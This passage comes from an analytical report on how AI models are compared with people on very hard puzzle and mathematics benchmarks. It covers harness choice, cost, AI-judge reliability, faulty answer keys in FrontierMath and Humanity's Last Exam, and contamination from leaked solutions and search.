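| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
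| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Reasoning effort made a large difference with the standard harness but hardly any with the Provider Adapter. Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness at maximum effort. On games solved with both harnesses at the same setting, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens in total and was over three times faster.

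Runs with more effort also mostly cost less, probably because a model that understands a game wastes fewer turns on it. On the 55 games in the semi-private set, the best run with the standard harness cost about $475 per game, and the best with the Provider Adapter cost about $342. People cost about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. ARC Prize notes that most of the $13 pays for a person's time, and that the electricity equivalent of the brain's energy would cost well under a cent. All twelve model runs exceeded the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's own testing policy.

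That policy specifies a single run, which makes small differences hard to interpret. In the standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning, but one run of each isn't enough to tell whether that would happen again.

When a benchmark has two harnesses, people can easily compare scores from different ones. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that coverage of the launch, including some by the outlet that published the article, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard harness, in which Astra scored 62.7%, about eight times as high.

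In July, The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* ranked Sol's 38.3% above the 30.2% that ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives for Anthropic's model. Sol had used OpenAI's harness on the public games, while Opus 5 had used the official harness on the semi-private games. It is also unclear which games are easier, because *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public ones as easier for both people and AI, while ARC Prize's current policy describes them as harder. In the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the description in *ARC-AGI-3*.

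### A common harness or the best one?

The argument for a common harness is that it tests every model under the same conditions, so differences in scores should come from the models. It also excludes help from the people who build harnesses. The foundation had researchers build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on others. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game without help and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. On another game it scored 0% both ways. A strategy worked out in advance solved the games it suited but didn't help on others, so the 97.1% partly measured the researchers' ingenuity.

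The argument for testing each model in its best harness is that nobody uses a model in the shared one. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning through a long task and sells them that way, so a harness that discards the reasoning doesn't test the product OpenAI sells. A supposedly neutral harness can also favour the company whose model is least affected by its restrictions.

In remarks reported by The Decoder, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet ruled out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that any customer can use. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates a "potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and costs. In April, ARC Prize had planned to use only a common set-up for official scores. It now publishes results from both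 harnesses, with labels.

The standard harness is a reasonable choice for comparing models with one another, although it measures a model's ability to take notes as well as its ability to learn a game. The Provider Adapter is better for comparing models with people, because the human testers didn't forget their reasoning after every move, and keeping a model's reasoning gives it no information about the game that it hadn't worked out itself. With the Provider Adapter, Astra has overtaken the human baseline. At maximum effort it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI.

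ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness where it could write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. Because the human testers had no tools, not even a scratch pad, ARC Prize treats this as the performance of the model and its tools together.

Other groups have reported higher scores on the public games. NVIDIA reports that Claude Opus 5, which scored 30% in the official test, reached 100% inside its AVO agent system. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game and use it to plan. Their system scored 99% with two Claude models and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol. But they reran every game on which it scored below 80, using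 a stronger model or setting, and kept the higher score, while the human testers got one attempt. These results are good evidence of what a well-designed system can do, but they aren't a like-for-like comparison with the human testers.

### A checklist for a fair comparison

Published guidance covers much of what a reader should look for. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological abilities, asks for the number of people, their qualifications and how the organisers recruited them. It also asks for the testing conditions, the resources people had and any differences between their test and the AI's. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* adds that people and AI should get the same instructions, examples, response format and tools. For very hard puzzles, those requirements lead to the following questions:

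- Who were the people, and did the organisers measure their score or assume it?
- Did people and models attempt the same problems? If people tried only a sample, how did the organisers choose it, and how wide is the confidence interval?
- Did both get the same instructions, including any solving tips?
- How long did people have, and what happened to those who ran out of time? What limit applied to the model's steps, text or spending?
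- Could both look things up, run programs and remember their earlier work?
- How many attempts does each score represent? An average team belongs beside pass@1, and the combined score of eight teams beside pass@8.
- Is the human figure a mean, a median or a best result, and does it include people who failed? *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks for a reason if it is neither a mean nor the same measure as the model's.
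- Did the reward encourage people to do what the score measures?
- Which harness and reasoning setting did the model use, what did the run cost, and did anyone repeat it?

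## Scoring answers, partial progress and faulty answer keys

Benchmark designers can score a response by whether the answer is right, whether the solver found it the way the puzzle's author intended, or how far the solver got.

A solver's final answer and their progress through the intended solution can differ even on a puzzle as small as "Count on Them". Solvers are meant to sort the clue answers by the numbers hidden in them, then read off the first letters, which spell MAST. Suppose one solver finds all four numbers but runs out of time before sorting. Another never notices the numbers, rearranges the first letters and happens to pick MAST over MATS and TAMS. If a benchmark marks only final answers, the second solver gets full marks and the first gets none.

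Most benchmarks mark the final answer, because a computer can check it easily. In FrontierMath, for example, Epoch AI gives one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else. A model that uses up its limit of a million tokens without submitting an answer also gets zero, however close it was.

### Exact match

The simplest way to score a final answer is exact match, which accepts a response only if it equals the reference answer after minor clean-up, such as ignoring capitalization and punctuation. This suits hunt puzzles but works badly when people can reasonably write the same answer in several ways.

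*PUZZLING-BENCH* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 23,777 puzzles from Puzzling Stack Exchange, a website where hobbyists post riddles, ciphers, logic puzzles and other puzzles for one another. Most are much shorter than a Mystery Hunt puzzle. The person who posts a puzzle almost always knows the answer already and marks the correct reply as accepted. Sharma and colleagues took all 30,526 questions in the site's archive and removed those that moderators had closed or that had no accepted answer. Each puzzle has a posting date, which helps with checks for contamination.

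The answer clean-up turns "forty-two" into 42, removes openings like "the answer is" and treats 1/2 as equal to 0.5, but it still misses obvious matches. One riddle asks what is at the beginning of eternity and the end of time and space, and the reference answer is "letter E". The scoring accepted "The letter E" from Claude Opus 5.5 but rejected "E" from OpenAI's GPT-6.1.

When exact match fails, an AI judge reads the puzzle, the reference answer, the full accepted reply and the model's response, and decides whether the response gives the same solution as the reference. The judge is instructed not to solve the puzzle itself. It must reject a response that hedges between several answers or doesn't get every part of a multi-part puzzle right.

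Exact match caught only 45–60% of the answers that this process finally accepted. The nine models tested scored between 28% and 75% with the judge, and would have scored between 17% and 43% without it.

Exact match accepts only 45–60% of models' correct answers, so it understates scores and penalises some models more than others. Two models that each solve 60% of the puzzles could score 27% and 36% just because they phrase their answers differently.

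Benchmarks can also control the form of the answer, as FrontierMath does, so that a program can compare mathematical values instead of text, but this is hard to do for riddles.

### How good is the judge?

The AI judge determines about half of each Puzzling-Bench score, so Sharma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol judge the same responses. Each pair of judges agreed on 95–97% of 1,540 verdicts. Changing the judge changed each model's score by at most 1.6 percentage points, and no judge favoured its own company's models by as much as one point.

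Small judge models did much worse. On a separate set of responses from open models, Llama-3.1-8B was 14 points more lenient than Opus 4.8, and Qwen3-14B was 8 points stricter.

The three-way check is good evidence that the choice of strong model as judge hardly matters, but weaker evidence that the verdicts are right, because it compares AI judges with one another rather than with people. Sharma and colleagues point out that all three could misread the same correct answer. Having a person mark about a hundred of the responses would help show how often this happens.

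The choice of reference answer mattered slightly more than the choice of judge. People on this website hide solutions behind spoiler tags, and Sharma and colleagues at first used the text behind the first tag as the reference, which was sometimes only a step in the reasoning. In one case it was a remark about a cipher, and the answer, TRON, came three tags later. They switched to having Opus 4.8 extract the final answer from the full reply, and a person checked 50 of these extractions. Forty-six were correct, two included extra explanation and two were impossible to verify. The old method had got five of the same 50 wrong.

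Better reference answers lowered Opus 5.5's score from 68.9% to 66.1%. The judge had been accepting partial answers to puzzles with several parts because it had only a fragment of the correct answer to compare them against.

Mathematical answers are harder to judge because two correct answers can look completely different. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) used 4,181 Olympiad-level problems to compare two judges, GPT-5 mini and Omni-Judge, which was originally supplied with the problems.

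Omni-Judge rejected a GPT-5 answer that was equivalent to the reference answer because the two expressions had different structures. The reference answer was the sum of min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) as i runs from 1 to n, and GPT-5 gave n(n + 1)/3, rounded up. The two are equal for every n. For n = 3, for example, the sum is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and the formula also gives 4. GPT-5 mini accepted the response when it was the judge.

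Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini disagreed about 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians examined 100 of these. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the examined cases where both the problem and its reference answer were sound. The choice of judge changed which model came first, and it mattered most on the hardest problems, where one model scored 12 points lower with Omni-Judge than with GPT-5 mini. A judge that is adequate for easy problems can therefore give strong models scores that are too low on hard ones, and a reader might conclude that progress has stalled.

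### Puzzling-Bench's scores and its unsolved puzzles

For their main comparison, Sharma and colleagues gave nine models the same 255 text puzzles, with one attempt at each and no tools. About 40 of the puzzles included hints from the person who posted them. GPT-6.1 scored highest, at 74.8% (95% confidence interval 69–80%).

These scores leave out any puzzle on which the run failed, usually because the model hit a ten-minute limit or the connection returned an error. This inflates the scores of slow models, because they tend to time out on the puzzles that are hardest for them. When Sharma and colleagues reran 26 of the puzzles left out of Grok 4.7's score, it fell from 55.0% to 50.6%.

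Counting every failed run as a wrong answer gives a lower limit for each model:

| Model | Failed runs | Published score | Score if failed runs count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 5 | 74.8% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23 | 62.9% | 57.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 26 | 60.7% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 20 | 51.1% | 47.1% |

GPT-6.1 still leads by a wide margin, but GPT-5.6 Sol moves from fifth place to third. The last column is probably too harsh, since some failures had nothing to do with the puzzle and a model might have solved other puzzles with more time.

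No run failed on 193 of the puzzles, and none of the nine models solved 17 of those. Many of the 17 hide a message in their presentation. Only three are ordinary riddles, out of 75 in the set.

One of those three is a riddle about something that is gone before you know it, yet goes on and on. The accepted answer is "Pi/pie", a pun on the endless digits of pi and a dessert that people eat quickly. GPT-6.1 answered "Time", and Opus 5.5 answered "Time (the present moment)". Exact match and the judge both correctly mark these as different from the reference. But "time" is also a sensible answer, and many people would prefer it.

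One of the benchmark's authors, who knows the website well, estimates that about 5% of its puzzles have more than one valid answer. That would be about ten of the 193, and they are more likely than other puzzles to end up among the 17, because a model can give a valid answer and still be marked wrong. Models might also solve some of the 17 on a second attempt. When Sharma and colleagues reran two of the models on about 210 puzzles with identical prompts, between 9 and 13 changed from right to wrong and a similar number from wrong to right. The 17 are good candidates for puzzles that models can't solve, but somebody should check each one first.

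### Right answers without the intended solution

A person or model can also match the answer key without solving the puzzle. One team at the 2026 Mystery Hunt did this by guessing STOP, according to Irpan (2026), who describes several other such guesses by the same team.

In Jumping to Conclusions, the team knew four of the seven parts needed for the extraction. Irpan wrote a program to list what the answer could look like, noticed OMI???D in the output and suggested a word that fitted both the pattern and the theme. Irpan wasn't sure the team should submit the word, since the pattern was only one of hundreds of possibilities, but somebody else submitted it and it was correct.

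In another puzzle, the team eventually needed an eight-letter game involving trains and dice. Irpan suggested Monopoly. Teammates objected that Monopoly isn't really about trains, but nobody had a better idea, so they entered the answer that Monopoly implied, which was correct.

The team also backsolved several puzzles, working out their answers from other parts of the hunt. On one of these, Imaginary Factorizations, it got stuck after the first step and backsolved the answer later. After the event, somebody gave the puzzle to GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved it directly in 41 minutes, but an answer checker would give the team and the model the same mark.

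Irpan's strangest example comes from a metapuzzle with 26 given numbers. The team had a theory about what the numbers meant, and a teammate used it to work out the answer to a puzzle they hadn't solved. The answer was right, but the theory was completely wrong.

A good guess takes skill, and Irpan's relied on a feel for themes and on partial results the team had worked to get. These answers should all count if the benchmark is meant to test whether a solver can get answers by any means, but not if it is meant to test whether the solver can carry out the intended chain of reasoning.

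The waiting times at a hunt discourage bad guesses. On one puzzle, Irpan's team was unsure of only the last letter and asked the organisers to confirm it, because a wrong guess would have meant waiting over ten minutes.

Benchmarks usually have no such penalty. This makes little difference when each puzzle gets one scored attempt, because a model can't keep guessing until it is right. But suppose a model has narrowed the answer to ten equally likely words. One guess has a 10% chance of being right, and eight different guesses have an 80% chance of including the right word, although the model knows no more about the puzzle. A pass@8 score therefore includes more credit for guessing than a pass@1 score.

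Li and colleagues read the models' responses to PuzzleWorld and found no correct answer that lacked the necessary reasoning. They argue that hunt puzzles discourage lucky guesses by design. This is plausible for PuzzleWorld, since each puzzle stands alone and the possible answers include most of the dictionary. But their check depends on what the models wrote, and a model can write a plausible explanation for an answer it guessed.

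Ballon and colleagues found that GPT-5 got the mark for a correct answer that no one could have reached by reasoning. The question, from a 2023 mathematics contest, asks for the smallest positive integer that doesn't appear in any of the contest's problem statements, which nobody can work out without the question papers.

### Partial progress

Scoring the steps as well as the answer would at least partly distinguish the two solvers of "Count on Them". PuzzleWorld does this with stepwise accuracy, which gives a response a score of k/n if the last annotated step it completes successfully is step k of n.

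"Count on Them" has four steps, so the solver who found the numbers but never sorted the answers would score 2/4, or 50%. The solver who guessed MAST would score 100%, because reaching the last step earns full credit even if the earlier ones are missing. Li and colleagues chose this rule because experienced solvers often skip steps. They give the example of someone who has I, L and R with a gap after the I, and fills in ICLR (a machine-learning conference) without solving the remaining clue. Stepwise accuracy therefore gives credit for partial progress, which a final-answer score doesn't, but both give full credit for a correct guess.

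GPT-4o marks each response by checking each annotated step in turn to see whether the response includes it. Li and colleagues first tried asking in a single request for the furthest step the response reached, but the judge sometimes returned a score above 100%.

In a check of the judge on 20 randomly chosen puzzles, its scores had a correlation of 0.83 with people's scores and differed from them by about 8 percentage points on average, which is less than half a step in a typical solution. This is encouraging, but with only 20 puzzles, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is wide, from about 0.61 to 0.93.

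The scoring rule also magnifies the effect of wrongly credited steps, because only the last credited step counts. If the judge wrongly credits step five of a five-step puzzle, a response with no correct steps scores 100% instead of zero. Suppose the judge wrongly credits each step one time in 20. Such a response would average about 14%, compared with 5% if the score were simply the share of steps credited.

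Li and colleagues also had another model reword 10% of o3's solutions, and found that the judge's scores changed little. They take this to suggest that the judge can credit alternative solutions. But a reworded solution still uses the same steps, so the test shows only that wording has little effect on the scores. A fairer test would use solutions that reach the answer in a different way, such as the rearranged letters of MAST.

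o3 solved 14% of the puzzles but had a stepwise accuracy of 40%. If each solved puzzle scored 100%, those puzzles contribute 14 of the 40 points. The other 26 come from the 86% of puzzles that o3 didn't solve, on which its stepwise accuracy averaged about 30%.

This is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' statement that o3 scored zero on most puzzles. If exactly half the puzzles scored zero and another 14% scored 100%, the remaining 36% would have to average about 71% to produce the overall figure. If more than half scored zero, that average would have to be even higher. Solutions have about five steps, so o3 would nearly always have either missed the first step or got to within a step or two of the end.

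That could happen, but a simpler explanation is that zero was o3's most common score, though on no more than half of the puzzles. If so, o3 got at least one step right more often than the statement implies, which weakens the case that the first step is the main obstacle.

Stepwise accuracy also barely changes with the puzzles' difficulty. o3 scored 41% on easy puzzles, 39% on medium ones and 40% on hard ones, even though the share it solved was nearly twice as large for easy puzzles as for hard ones. Among the puzzles it failed, it must therefore have got slightly further on the hard ones than on the easy ones. Perhaps much of the difficulty in a Puzzled Pint puzzle comes late in the solution, or perhaps the judge gives too much credit to long solutions.

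Models also rank differently by stepwise accuracy. QVQ-72B-Preview, an open model from 2024, solved 1.4% of the puzzles but had a stepwise accuracy of 30%, while Claude Opus 4 solved 4.5% and had a stepwise accuracy of 25%. Li and colleagues see promising reasoning in QVQ's result. Its stepwise accuracy could also be higher because a response that tries many ideas is more likely to include some of the annotated steps.

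One of their training experiments raises the same doubt. They trained a small open model on the written solutions to 80% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Its stepwise accuracy rose from 5% to 11%, but it still solved only one of about 130 test puzzles. The model may have become better at reasoning, as its small gains on some other visual tests suggest, but it may also have learned to write in the style of the annotations, which would make its steps easier for the judge to match.

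Stepwise accuracy is most useful when nearly every model scores close to zero on final answers, because it can show differences between models that the final scores don't. It can't replace the final score, because a model can get 40% of the way through every puzzle without solving any of them.

### When the answer key is wrong

All of these methods assume that the answer key is correct. If 10% of the reference answers are wrong, a solver who gets every problem right will score only about 90%, because their correct answers to those problems won't match the key.

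Let a be the share of problems that an imperfect solver answers correctly. If key errors are equally common on easy and hard problems, and the solver never matches a wrong key by accident, the score is a(1 − e). The next table gives this score for two error rates, and the share of the solver's apparent failures that are caused by wrong keys, which is ae/(1 − a(1 − e)).

| Truly solved | Score, 5% of keys wrong | Failures due to the key | Score, one third of keys wrong | Failures due to the key |
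|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% | 0.3% | 3.3% | 2% |
| 30% | 28.5% | 2% | 20% | 13% |
| 60% | 57% | 7% | 40% | 33% |
| 95% | 90% | 49% | 63% | 86% |

Very hard benchmarks can hide errors in their answer keys for a long time, partly because a problem that no model can solve gets a score of zero whether its key is right or wrong. When models can solve only 5% of the problems, wrong keys cause a tiny fraction of their failures, so anyone who checks failures at random will mostly find bad reasoning. Once models can solve 95%, a 5% error rate in the key accounts for about half of the failures.

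The other reason is that few people can check the problems. When a puzzle at a hunt has the wrong answer on file, teams complain within hours, and the metapuzzle that uses the answer may not work. Only the author and one or two reviewers might check a research-level mathematics problem, so a mistake subtle enough for the author to miss can get past the reviewers too.

FrontierMath is the clearest case. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. After people had checked them, the organisation released a corrected version on 12 June, which addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems. It corrected 135 and removed 12:

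| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

Tier 4 had a slightly lower error rate than the other tiers (38% versus 43%), but Epoch AI removed 14% of Tier 4's problems, compared with under 2% of the rest. A faulty problem may be harder to repair when very few people understand it.

A perfect solver might have scored above 58% even with errors in 42% of the problems, because some errors may have left the intended answer clear enough for a model to give it. If only the third of the problems flagged in May had errors that prevented this, the maximum score would have been about 67%.

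The correction raised all scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reproduces Epoch AI's announcement. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first on the corrected version when it came out.

The formula predicts this pattern. Multiplying every model's score by the same 1 − e preserves the ranking but narrows the gaps. With a third of the keys wrong, models that truly solve 60% and 90% of the problems would score 40% and 60%, so a gap of 30 points shrinks to 20. The old FrontierMath scores therefore ranked models reasonably well but were a poor measure of how much mathematics any of them could do. Scores from before June 2026 also aren't comparable with later ones unless somebody has rerun the older model.

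Humanity's Last Exam has similar problems. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside experts check all 2,500 questions, compared the answers with repeated attempts by several AI models, and had their own experts make the final decisions. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed the other 689 as uncertain. Many of the revised questions had mistakes only in the written explanation, which doesn't affect scores.

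One question concerned a technique for speeding up language models, in which a fast model drafts text and a slower one accepts or rejects each piece. Solvers had to give the acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The answer key gave a rate below 1 because hardware introduces small rounding differences, but the correct theoretical answer is exactly 1.

The corrections raised GPT-5.2's score on the text questions from 33% to 43%. On the questions where Zhai and colleagues had changed the problem or the answer, its score rose from 14% to 52%. These questions must make up about a quarter of the text questions, since a 38-point rise on them raised the full score by 10 points.

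The same figures imply that GPT-5.2 scored about 40% on the other questions, compared with 52% on the corrected ones, so the faulty questions were apparently easier than average once corrected. This makes sense because a wrong key could get an easy question past the benchmark's filter. The 40% is too low if some of the uncertain questions have wrong keys.

Another possible reason is that Zhai and colleagues let models propose corrections during the review. Where the experts were unsure, the revised answers may have leaned towards those that models tend to produce. The experts made the final decisions, but in a fully independent check they would have worked out their own answers before seeing any from a model.

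An earlier review, limited to the same benchmark's chemistry and biology questions, found that about 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the benchmark's expert reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question, and the organisers hadn't required a full accuracy check.

Strong models are now among the best tools for finding such errors, because people can check the answers on which the models and the key disagree. In Ballon and colleagues' study, a mathematician had already gone through every problem twice, yet 14 of the 100 disputed answers led to further faults in the problems or the key. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n², and the key lists four pairs. But 9 and 2 also work, since 9² + 2² = 85 is divisible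 by 9 × 2 − 1 = 17. GPT-5 had given the complete answer. GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because its instructions were to trust the key, while Omni-Judge marked it right.

A benchmark can also be scored without anyone knowing the answers in advance. For FrontierMath Erdős, a collection of 68 mathematical conjectures, Epoch AI has models write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A lucky guess without a proof earns no credit. Someone still has to translate each conjecture into Lean, and a mistake in the translation could let a model prove the wrong statement. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already translated 50 of the 68. Epoch AI used AI to translate the other 18 and warns that errors may remain.

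## Contamination by known puzzles and solutions

Even with a perfect answer key, a right answer doesn't show that a model solved the puzzle, because the model may have been exposed to the puzzle or its solution before or during the test. This exposure is called contamination. The table shows three ways it can happen, using the example puzzle "Count on Them", whose answer is MAST. The table also includes practice on similar puzzles, which people often count as contamination.

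| Route | What happened |
|---|---|
| Leaked solution | The training data included a page explaining that the answer is MAST |
| Leaked puzzle | The training data included the four clues but no solution |
| Search | The model looked up the puzzle on the web during the test and found the answer |
| Practice | The model trained on many similar puzzles, but never on this one |

A leaked solution does the most obvious damage, because the model can answer without working out the puzzle, for example without noticing numbers hidden in the words. If only the puzzle leaks, much less is given away, because the model still has to find the method. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) studied the two kinds of leak separately by training versions of GPT-2, which is tiny by today's standards, from scratch. Some models were given only the questions from some tests, and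 others were given the questions with their answers. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024), contaminated training raised scores on all the tests, but the benefit didn't consistently grow as the leaked items appeared more often.

### Finding the answer during the test

A model that can search the web may find the answer even if its training data was clean. In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues recorded the pages that three of Perplexity's search agents retrieved while answering Humanity's Last Exam. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found a copy of the test with its answers on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. Blocking that site lowered accuracy on the affected questions by about 15%. Because so few questions were affected, the block would change the overall score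 by at most half a percentage point, although other websites may have leaked answers too.

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found larger effects, of up to 4%, on medical tests. Many exam-preparation sites and forums copy medical exam questions, so the answers are easy to find. Agents benefited when they found the answer itself, but finding only the question or its source didn't consistently help. Finding the answer may not raise the score if the model can already answer correctly without searching. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions on one test, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without.

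Puzzle hunts are more exposed to contamination than most tests because their organisers publish the solutions. Blocking Hugging Face would help little if a model could still open the hunt's own archive. Wang and colleagues saw a similar problem with Valyu, an agent that seems to rely on curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical research. Valyu found leaked answers to none of the 100 exam questions, but to 78% of the questions on a test built from PubMed articles.

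Switching off search would prevent this, but it would also make some puzzles unfair. A solver of Mass Confusion, the Mystery Hunt puzzle about Massachusetts place names, might reasonably look up how people pronounce Peabody. As a compromise, *BrowseComp-Plus* tests search on a fixed collection of human-checked documents instead of the live web. A hunt benchmark could do the same with an encyclopedia and some dictionaries, though the choice of documents would hint at what solvers need.

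### Is practice contamination?

Practice on similar puzzles doesn't meet the definition of contamination, because the model has never seen the test puzzle or its solution. People practise too, and nobody would call their experience contamination. In PuzzleWorld, enthusiasts solved about three times as many puzzles as novices, probably in part because they had seen similar ones.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, write that training for a type of test is "not a malpractice" but argue that it distorts comparisons. On MMLU, newer models seemed to use their training compute better than older ones. After they adjusted for how much the models had trained on that type of task, newer and older models followed the same trend. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*,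 recommend giving every model the same preparation before testing it.

Developers have plenty of practice material. *Enigmata* covers 36 types of puzzle, each with a program that can generate unlimited examples and another that checks the answers. Companies also sell practice problems for particular benchmarks. Turing's *Multimodal STEM HLE++* advertises a pack of 1,100 problems as "proven to hillclimb" Humanity's Last Exam, meaning that training on it raises the score. A sales page is poor evidence that the pack works, but it shows a market for such training.

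Whether practice should count as learning depends partly on how widely it helps. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo 3, a language model with public training data, on reworked versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves but hardly changed on a related test of detective puzzles. They call this shallow generalisation, because the model improved on the benchmark but not on similar tasks. The detective test is a weak comparison, since Olmo 3 scored barely above chance on it and the test may have been too hard to show any improvement. By contrast, training on Enigmata's puzzles also improved a large model's results in mathematics and science.

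A model that had practised on hundreds of puzzles with hidden numbers would probably solve "Count on Them" quickly. Hunts reuse such tricks, so its score would be good evidence that it can solve hunt puzzles. But the score would be weaker evidence that it can work out an unfamiliar method, which is what Li and colleagues designed PuzzleWorld to test.

Training on a similar puzzle can also come very close to training on the solution. A model that has learned the solution to a puzzle with the same four answers but different clues hardly needs to solve "Count on Them". Developers usually filter their training data by looking for long stretches of text that also appear in a test, which misses this kind of overlap. Spiesberger and colleagues tried several such filters on training items that matched programming problems in substance but not in wording, and none removed more than 6.5% of those items.

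### What EnigmaEval's privacy protected

Both hunt benchmarks use puzzles that were already online with full solutions. Solvers' accounts can also reveal the key idea. For example, anyone who has read an account of solving Mass Confusion knows to think about pronunciation.

The format of Puzzled Pint's solutions may have accidentally offered some protection against contamination. Li and colleagues describe the solutions as images that text-recognition software often misread, so a developer collecting text from the web could have missed many of them. PuzzleWorld removed any such protection by publishing every solution as typed steps with the answer.

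Scale Labs originally kept EnigmaEval private to protect the test and because some puzzle authors didn't want their work distributed widely. Researchers could request access through a form. The restriction kept the typed-out puzzles and the collected answer key off the web, but anyone could already download the original puzzles and solutions from the events' archives. A model could therefore have learned a solution from those archives even if its developer had never seen EnigmaEval.

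Testing a model also usually means sending the puzzles to the company that runs it. Epoch AI notes that Scale Labs tested most models after the benchmark first came out, and that the leaderboard marks those results with a contamination warning.

Scale Labs released the open version on 23 July 2026. Developers can now train on its clean text and answers, deliberately or by accident, and a model with web search may find them during a test. Training on the open version can't have raised the scores of models that finished training before the release. One of these, Claude Fable 5, was available in June 2026 and scored 39%, while the best score on the leaderboard in July 2025 was 13%. The original archives may explain part of that rise.

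### Asking a model to recall the puzzle

One way to test for contamination is to ask a model for something it could know only from its training data. Li and colleagues randomly chose 40 of the 84 PuzzleWorld puzzles that o3 had answered correctly and asked o3 to reconstruct their flavour text. GPT-4o compared the results with the originals and found no matches. If o3 had been able to recite five or more of the 84, there was about a 96% chance that at least one would have been among the 40. The check may come from an earlier run, since o3's published score implies about 95 correct answers rather than 84.

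Li and colleagues conclude that there is little to no evidence of leakage. The check is good evidence that o3 hadn't memorised many of the introductions, but o3 could still have memorised the answers. A page that explains a solution might not repeat the introduction, and a model may learn a short answer without learning the introduction to the puzzle.

A more informative test would give the model only the puzzle's title and the name of the event, and ask for the answer. A model that replied MAST to "Count on Them" would almost certainly have seen the solution. A wrong reply would be much weaker evidence that it had not, because the model might still recall the answer when given the full puzzle.

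Sharma and colleagues gave models 100 Puzzling-Bench puzzles with the images missing, and GPT-6.1 still solved 28%. Their explanation is that the text alone is enough to solve some of the puzzles. The results by date fit this, since GPT-6.1 solved 32% of the 20 puzzles posted after its training data ended and 26% of those from 2020 or earlier. With so few new puzzles, the difference means little, but memorisation should have produced a higher score on the older ones.

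### Puzzles newer than the training data

One test for contamination compares a model's scores on puzzles from before and after its training cutoff, the date after which no material entered its training data. If leaked solutions are raising the model's score, it should do worse on the later puzzles. This test doesn't depend on what the model can recite.

Puzzling-Bench includes 254 puzzles posted in May and June 2026, and the main comparison of nine models used 56 of them. Six of the models have stated training cutoffs before May. The other three have cutoffs in June, so they could have trained on some of these puzzles.

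| Model | Training cutoff | Score, 2020 or earlier | Score, May–June 2026 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | 66.7% | 60.7% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Before May 2026 | 63.6% | 56.0% | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Before May 2026 | 61.3% | 53.6% | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 | Before May 2026 | 76.7% | 66.7% | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | Before May 2026 | 63.6% | 53.5% | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Before May 2026 | 29.6% | 19.6% | 10 |
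| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | June 2026 | 49.7% | 33.9% | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Before May 2026 | 54.9% | 36.5% | 18 |
| Grok 4.7 | June 2026 | 56.5% | 32.0% | 24 |

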